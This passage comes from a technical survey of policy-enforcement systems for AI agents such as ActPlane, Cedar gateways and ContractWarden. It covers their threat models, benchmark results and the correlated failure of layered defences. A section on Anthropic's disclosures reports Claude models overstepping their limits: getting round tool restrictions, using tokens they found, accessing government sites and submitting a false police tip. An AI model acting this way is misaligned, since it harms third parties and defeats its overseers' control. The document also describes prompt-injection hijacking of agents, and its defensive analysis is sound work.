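| Reasoning or communication | Explain your reasoning before making changes | 17% |
| The contents of files | Prefer `const` to `let` | 38% |
| A single event | Never push to the main branch | 29% |
| Several events | Run all the tests before committing | 16% |

So software could observe 83% of the policies in some way. ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, so it can't enforce policies that depend on them, and Zheng and colleagues recommend ordinary code-checking tools for those. That leaves 607 policies, or 45%. The 16% that need a record of earlier events are the kind Kaptein and colleagues meant by policies on paths, and 81% of the repositories had at least one such policy.

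Of the 1,127 observable policies, only 26.4% spell out every command and path they refer to. The other 73.6% need context that the sentence doesn't contain. Of all the policies, 64.2% depend on the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depend on the current task, such as a rule against updating dependencies "without approval".

This limits the usefulness of a fixed set of rules, especially for the policies ActPlane can enforce. About 42% of the policies on file contents are self-contained, and they make up most of the self-contained policies in the study. Subtracting them leaves only about 80 among the 607 policies ActPlane can enforce, or 13%. For the other 87%, somebody has to read the project or the user's request before writing the rule. The study sampled popular coding projects, many of them about AI agents, so the share could be quite different for something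 like a company's refund policy.

### Rules the agent can't remove

Zheng and colleagues want the agent to write many of these rules itself, because it already reads the project and the request. This raises the worry that a hijacked agent would write useless rules or delete good ones.

ActPlane deals with deletion through timing. A privileged program loads the engine and a first set of rules before the agent starts, and the agent has no permission to change them. Later, the agent can add rules for itself and its sub-agents:

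policy(*D*) = policy(parent(*D*)) + local(*D*)

*D* is a domain, a group of processes under the same rules. A checker in the kernel rejects any change that removes an inherited rule, weakens its effect or adds a label that opens one of its gates.

If a malicious web page takes over Alice's agent halfway through a session, the agent may write useless rules for itself, or none, but the rules Alice loaded at the start still apply. Zheng and colleagues therefore claim a safety guarantee only for Alice's rules. They describe the agent's own rules as help for an agent that is cooperative but makes mistakes.

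The stronger guarantee means that the agent can't remove a rule, but the rule can still be wrong. ActPlane treats a rule written by a language model the same as one written by a security engineer, provided it loads in time. Zheng and colleagues also leave the compiler out of the trusted computing base, arguing that its bugs can weaken only the agent's own rules. That seems wrong, because the early rules go through the compiler too, and a mistranslated one would stay wrong for the whole session. Galletta more sensibly counts BPFence's compiler and loader among the parts that users must trust.

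ActPlane's enforcement also depends on the kernel. Its threat model excludes attackers who compromise the kernel or gain the right to load eBPF programs.

### Does it stop more violations?

The main test used 38 rules from 15 of the repositories. For each rule, a model wrote five recordings of plausible coding work. Two obeyed the rule, often narrowly. The other three broke it, one each through a direct tool call, a script, and an action hidden behind a harmless-looking command. Zheng and colleagues replayed each recording, gave the agent up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the result.

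The ActPlane paper compares the system with a model that approves each tool call, fixed text patterns for tool calls, and FIDES, the taint-tracking method that Microsoft Agent Framework also offers. It also tests ActPlane without its explanations.

| System | Violations resolved (of 114) | Harmless recordings wrongly flagged (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Model approving tool calls | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns | 38 | 28 |
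| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

Zheng and colleagues' summary says ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the methods they compared it with. The 3.2 comes from comparing ActPlane with its own engine without the explanations. Compared with the three other methods, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many.

Most of that advantage came from scripts and hidden commands. All the systems did about equally well on direct tool calls, but the three tool-call methods caught almost none of the hidden violations. This is expected given where each system runs its checks, and the benchmark deliberately includes many hidden violations. The result is still good evidence that the kernel engine catches what it should.

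The comparison with the version without explanations is harder to interpret. ActPlane detected 88 violations with explanations and 86 without. But the judge was instructed to count a block as a success only if the agent became aware of the violation, so a commit that failed with an unexplained error could count as a miss. It was also instructed to count a visible warning as a success even if the agent didn't finish complying. The explanations clearly help an agent correct itself, but the table is weaker evidence of how many forbidden actions went through.

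ActPlane also wrongly flagged 18 of the 76 harmless recordings, or 24%. These cases were designed to be borderline, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. The version without explanations flagged only one, probably because many rules just send a warning and the judge counted an unnecessary warning as an error.

When Zheng and colleagues gave the translating model the evidence from the 28 missed violations and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane caught 26 of them. They don't report testing the revised rules on the harmless recordings, which would have shown whether the model had simply made the rules broader.

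A smaller test used complete coding tasks from OctoBench, a benchmark of how well agents follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues selected the 21 of its 217 tasks that had requirements ActPlane could enforce. Compared with no enforcement, scores rose by 9.9 points on the user's specific requests but by only 2.8 points on compliance checks. With 21 tasks, either gain could easily be due to chance.

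### Unsafe requests at work

The safety test used OpenAgentSafety, which has 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that can't be completed without doing something unsafe, such as sending out passwords or wiping a system's configuration. GPT-5.5 read each task description and wrote rules before the agent started, so the agent couldn't weaken them.

Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these (74%). In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message, in the contents of a file, or inside another service, such as a change to a database. ActPlane's hooks don't cover any of these.

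It also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had been safe anyway. These roughly 40 tasks accounted for about a third of its interventions.

The 74% reduction is substantial, but the rule writer had an advantage it wouldn't have against prompt injection. The request included the dangerous act, and the rule writer looked there for explicit paths and commands. In the attack on Alice, rules based only on her request might not mention her private key.

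### The cost in speed

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these tests, so the results don't include any slowdown from handling violations.

Cui and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns for ActPlane, 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical one. ActPlane is a rival to their own system, ContractWarden, which added 12% to 13% in the virtual machine and 36% to 62% on the physical one. Their results are consistent with the earlier ones, because their test programs did little except open and read files, and Zheng and colleagues reported that 100 rules raise the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds. An agent spends most of its time waiting for a model, so the earlier, lower percentages are the better guide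 for most users. A job that reads millions of small files would be closer to the higher ones.

Cui and colleagues also checked 19 security properties, of which ActPlane fully met nine. They chose the properties to suit ContractWarden's goals and ran each test on ActPlane only once, and they warn against treating the other ten as ten failures. The most worrying gap for users is the missing check on sending data.

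### From a sentence to a rule

GPT-5.5 translated all 607 enforceable policies into ActPlane's language in 34 minutes, at about three cents per policy. Only two needed a second attempt to compile. Two thirds of the resulting clauses used `notify`, which reminds the agent of a rule without preventing it from breaking the rule.

As with AWS's refund policy, a rule that compiles can still be wrong. Many Python developers start their tests with `python -m pytest`, and the rule for Alice's project probably wouldn't recognise that command, because the program that starts is `python`, not `pytest`. Her agent could then pass every test and still be unable to commit. Zheng and colleagues had two models cross-check the translations and had people review 100 of them, but they give no error rate. In the 38-rule test, overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false alarms.

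*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls a translation correct if it leads to the same decision as the original sentence in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the sentence may be ambiguous, as with the bank's cap on money "transferred".

A study of ordinary access control suggests how often translations go wrong. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences from software requirements and similar documents. Every translation compiled, and 95.7% preserved the sentence's meaning. The remaining errors are hard to find with structural tests, because a rule that opens a patient's whole medical record is well formed even if the sentence only lets someone view the patient's identifier. When the team planted errors of this kind in an earlier system's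 output, its structural tests caught only 9.2%.

Habib and colleagues instead translate each rule back into English and ask a model whether the original sentence states it. Combined with a few simple rule checks, this method flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds a sensible precaution by withholding the original sentence from the model that writes the English version, so that model can't read the intended meaning into a faulty rule. ActPlane could use the same method, and the extra minutes of review seem well worth it for rules loaded before the agent starts.

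ContractWarden avoids most of the translation by offering fewer choices. For each file or folder on a list, a model proposes "allow", "deny" or "no egress", which lets the agent read the data but then cuts off its network access. A person confirms every choice, and the agent can't start until the kernel has the complete list. This list is much easier to review than a page of ActPlane rules, but it can't require tests before a commit. Cui and colleagues haven't yet studied whether people choose well or start clicking "allow" automatically when the list is long.

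## The cases compared: what each has shown and what remains untested

ActPlane observes programs, files and network connections, while a Cedar gateway observes tool calls, so a company could reasonably want both. The table compares the nine cases on the points that determine what each can stop. For several products, the attacker column is inferred from where the check runs.

| Case | Where enforcement runs | Actions it covers | With no policy loaded | Attacker assumed | Best evidence |
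|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration frameworks | Agent's process | Tool calls made through the framework | Runs any well-formed call to a registered tool | None; left to developers | Outside tests, which found gaps |
| SoundGate | Separate process | Actions by tools that carry its wrapper | Releases new actions but still refuses repeats | Mainly timing faults, not an attacker | Proof about a model of the program |
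| Text guardrails | The application, often with a separate model | Messages the developer sends to them | Lets text through unchecked | Someone who writes harmful or deceptive text | Tests on fixed sets, some by outsiders |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Agent's process or a sidecar | Actions that reach its adapters | Allows everything, except in strict mode | A misbehaving agent that can't alter the engine | Outside tests of two versions |
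| Cedar in AgentCore | Separate gateway | Tool calls routed through the gateway | Blocks everything once an engine is attached | A hijacked model that can't change trusted facts | Proofs about the engine's model and about given rules |
| LGA | Separate judge, plus sandbox, tokens and log | Tool calls, compared with the task | Judge still applies the user's instructions | One who doesn't know the judge or adapt to it | Designer's tests on generated calls |
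| Arbiter-K | Local server between agent and model | Actions the model requests | Allows everything, in the sample code | One who controls what the model reads | Designers' replays of recorded attacks |
| AgentKernel | Separate kernel with adapters | Model, tool and memory traffic | Permits nothing, if a missing list counts as empty | A hijacked agent that can't avoid the adapters | Designers' statements |
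| ActPlane | Host's Linux kernel | Programs, files and connections | Allows everything | A hijacked agent without control of the kernel | Designers' replays and whole tasks, plus a rival's test |

The strongest evidence covers the smallest components. Khan's proofs cover the few rules by which SoundGate releases an action, and AWS's cover how Cedar evaluates a request. AgentKernel would control the most, and nobody has tested it. This is expected because small programs are easier to prove things about, but a buyer can't use a proof about one component as evidence for a whole installation.

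### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Ge's judges intercepted 93.0% to 98.5% of injection and poisoning calls, Arbiter-K blocked 92.95% of dangerous steps on OpenClaw, and ActPlane stopped 74% of unsafe behavior in personal-assistant tasks. These figures count different things, so they don't show that ActPlane is the weakest of the three. Ge's judges received one call at a time, along with the task it was supposed to serve. Arbiter-K received one step from a recorded attack that had already succeeded. ActPlane's figure is for whole tasks, in which an agent may take many actions.

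Converting a block rate for single calls into one for whole tasks requires knowing how the attacks work. Suppose a check blocks 95% of malicious calls, and its mistakes are independent. If an attack needs three malicious calls, it succeeds only when the check misses all three, so the check stops 1 − 0.05³, or 99.99%, of attacks. If any one of three calls would do the damage and the attacker tries them all, the check has to block all three, so it stops only 0.95³, or 86%, of attacks.

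False alarms also add up over a task. If a check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless calls, an agent that makes 50 harmless calls has a 64% chance of at least one wrong block, again assuming the errors are independent.

The size of the reported effect also depends on the denominator. ActPlane's 74% is a share of the 106 tasks in which the agent had behaved unsafely without it. Across all 361 tasks, the unsafe share fell from 29% to 8%. A paper could accurately report the same result as 74% fewer unsafe tasks, a drop of 22 percentage points or a safety rate of 92%.

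Ge acknowledges the problem when discussing InjecAgent, on which some agents without dedicated defenses fell for more than 60% of attacks. That figure is the share of attacks that compromised the whole agent, while Ge measures whether a judge flagged a call. Ge calls the two "not directly comparable" but then says that adding a judge reduces missed attacks to between 0% and 1%, which could lead readers to compare them anyway.

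The models and test sets also differ. GPT-4o-mini generated Ge's samples, older Claude models and GPT-4o produced Arbiter-K's recordings, and GPT-5.5 wrote the rules for ActPlane's safety test. To rank the systems fairly, researchers would need to test each one with the same live agent, tasks and attackers, and measure how much harm got through and how much legitimate work the agent finished.

Even then, somebody has to write the policies, and a careful Cedar policy might beat a careless ActPlane rule regardless of which engine is better. The best solution is probably to give every team the same plain-English requirements and the same amount of time, and to count the mistakes in their rules as part of the result.

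### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Most of these tests involve an attacker or an unsafe request, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases with neither. Claude models ran commands on an outside server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

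According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of this behavior to persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

The case with the clearest timeline is a false tip about a homicide, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and published its report on 9 October. The police themselves limited the harm by flagging the tip as spam and not forwarding it to their crime center, but they called the two-month delay unacceptable.

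Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behavior. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company also dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline, restricted its web tools and built software to detect and block the behaviors it had found.

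Search Engine Journal reports that the new measures blocked all the reported cases in a test. The test is worth running, but the engineers presumably knew about these cases when they designed the measures, so the result is weak evidence that the measures would block new kinds of unexpected actions.

Finding such cases is also hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents that were more serious, in which models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The scan left out a set of transcripts that included the fourth, from January, and Anthropic noticed this only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This result is compatible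 with the cases Anthropic disclosed a month later, because a search for severe incidents can miss lesser ones.

### Gaps the cases share

**Complete mediation in a real installation.** In all four serious incidents, Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate review of recent evaluations. In those run inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling, no model had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but models had taken advantage of various configuration mistakes.

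None of the nine cases provides evidence that rules out this kind of mistake at a customer's site. Zheng and colleagues promise only that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a configured hook, so an installation could still lack the hooks it needs. A company has to test its own installation by trying the forbidden routes, and repeat the test whenever somebody adds a tool or changes a network setting.

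**Rules that match what people meant.** Claude's instructions in the Philadelphia case barred it from steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. A policy engine that enforced them perfectly would have let the tip through. LGA's judge might have too, because Claude's assignment was to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and filling in a form fits that description fairly well.

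*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) treats turning an ambiguous request into limited permissions, without falling back on letting the agent do everything its user can, as an open problem. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends that an agent ask for clarification when the request is ambiguous. This is good advice when somebody is there to answer, but an agent running unattended needs permission to stop and report failure, especially since Anthropic found that many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

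Policies about several events need the most machinery and are also the hardest to write. Zheng and colleagues found that 95% of them depend on facts about the project or the current task, compared with 58% of policies about file contents.

**Harm from sequences of allowed actions.** In one of Anthropic's cases, a model read access tokens that a public website sends to its visitors' browsers and used them to query the server directly. The model was allowed to read the page and, in general, to make web requests. Labels for confidential data wouldn't have helped because the page was public. A rule against this would need to distinguish credentials an agent was given from credentials it found, and labels such as "public" and "trusted" don't record that difference.

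ActPlane's test with 38 rules probably comes closest to measuring control over sequences of actions, since a recording that obeys "run tests before committing" can end in the same commit as one that breaks it. But the test covers only sequences that someone had already written a rule against.

**Effects in the outside world.** A harness can record that a form went through, but not whether a detective acted on it. ActPlane, which monitors from the host's kernel, would have had little basis for allowing an agent to read a police web page while blocking it from submitting a tip, because both can appear as an encrypted connection to the same address. A check on tool calls could distinguish them if the browser tool reported submissions separately.

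Replays avoid outside effects altogether, which makes them safe to run but leaves this part untested.

**Replication by outsiders.** Independent teams have tested the orchestration frameworks and Microsoft's toolkit, and rivals have tested ActPlane and some of the guardrails. The main results for SoundGate, LGA and Arbiter-K still come from their designers. Those results may be right, but outside tests can find faults that a project's own tests miss. Microsoft's toolkit passed thousands of its own automated tests, and Peng and Wu still found stale authorizations in it.

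Preparing for outside review can reveal oversights before the reviewers start. While assembling material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed the transcripts its first scan had missed.

### When layers fail together

Many people respond to these gaps by adding layers, expecting one to catch what another misses. As with AgentKernel's filters, the benefit depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their failures are independent, and 10% if they miss the same ones.

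Real layers probably fall between these extremes, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose one fifth of attacks are well disguised, and each layer misses half of those and none of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. If the layers miss disguised attacks independently of each other, a quarter of the disguised attacks get past both, which is 5% of all attacks.

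| Number of layers | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if a fifth of attacks are hard | Missed if failures are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.25% | 10% |

With four layers, the assumption of independence makes the system look 125 times safer than it is in the middle column.

Ge's results allow a rough check of this with real models. On the Chinese samples, Qwen3.5-9B missed 3.5% of injection and poisoning calls, and GPT-4o-mini missed 7.0%. The cascade blocks a call only if both judges would block it, so its 8.1% miss rate is the share of calls that at least one judge missed. Adding the two judges' rates counts the shared misses twice, so both judges must have missed 3.5 + 7.0 − 8.1 = 2.4% of the calls. If the judges' misses were independent, that share would be about 0.25% (0.035 × 0.07).

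The two judges therefore shared roughly ten times as many misses as independent judges would have, or about 11 of the 457 attacks instead of one. The result was almost the same for the English samples (2.2% against a predicted 0.23%). Different companies made these models, so choosing a second judge from another company isn't enough to make the failures independent.

A judge and a kernel monitor should have less in common, since one reads the request and the other observes its effects. But they can still fail together if an action avoids both. Suppose 5% of attacks use a route that no layer covers, and two independent layers each miss 10% of the rest. Together they miss 5% + 95% × 1%, or about 6%, of all attacks, and adding layers on the covered routes can't bring that below 5%. Layers also fail together if somebody copies the same wrong refund limit into every layer's policy.

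*Clawed and Dangerous* also proposes five layers, from separating intent and plan to approving new skills, and sensibly calls them a scaffold, "not a correctness proof". Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker must defeat all of AgentKernel's defenses, but they have no evidence on whether the same failure could defeat several at once. Ge's run with all four layers doesn't provide that evidence either, because every block came from the judge.

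Measuring this would be fairly easy. In a replay, researchers can send every attack to every layer, even after one has blocked it, and publish which layers missed which attacks, since separate interception rates for each layer don't include that information.

### What the law requires

No law appears to require most agent products to pass an independent test of their enforcement. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An online shop's refund agent would probably not qualify. The Act does cover providers outside the EU that put AI systems on the EU market, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

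For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic recording of events, and providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties haven't started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws. It gives late technical standards as one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

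Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Logs would help investigators reconstruct an incident, and six months would have been long enough to preserve the record of the Philadelphia tip. But logs record what a system did and don't show what its checks would stop. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics chosen in advance, which comes closer to showing this. However, it sets no minimum interception rate, and for most of the listed uses the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

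The amended Act mentions agents in its rules for outside assessors. It creates a code, AIH 0401, to identify assessment bodies qualified to examine emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", but the code doesn't include a test for them to run.

The United States emphasizes reporting. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials said on 9 October that they now require AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. This could shorten the time between discovering an incident and disclosing it. In the Philadelphia case, however, Anthropic discovered nothing for the first 72 of the 83 days before publication.

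An outside laboratory could run a useful conformance test without waiting for new laws. It could install a product as its documentation recommends and attempt the same forbidden action through a tool call, a script and a direct connection. It could then repeat the attempts with no policy loaded, with the policy engine switched off, and after pressing stop. Toyoda and colleagues have already built part of such a test, and Khan has built another. Neither part needs a language model, so other laboratories could repeat both exactly. The laboratory could not certify that a customer's rules are right, because that depends on what the customer wants the agent to do.
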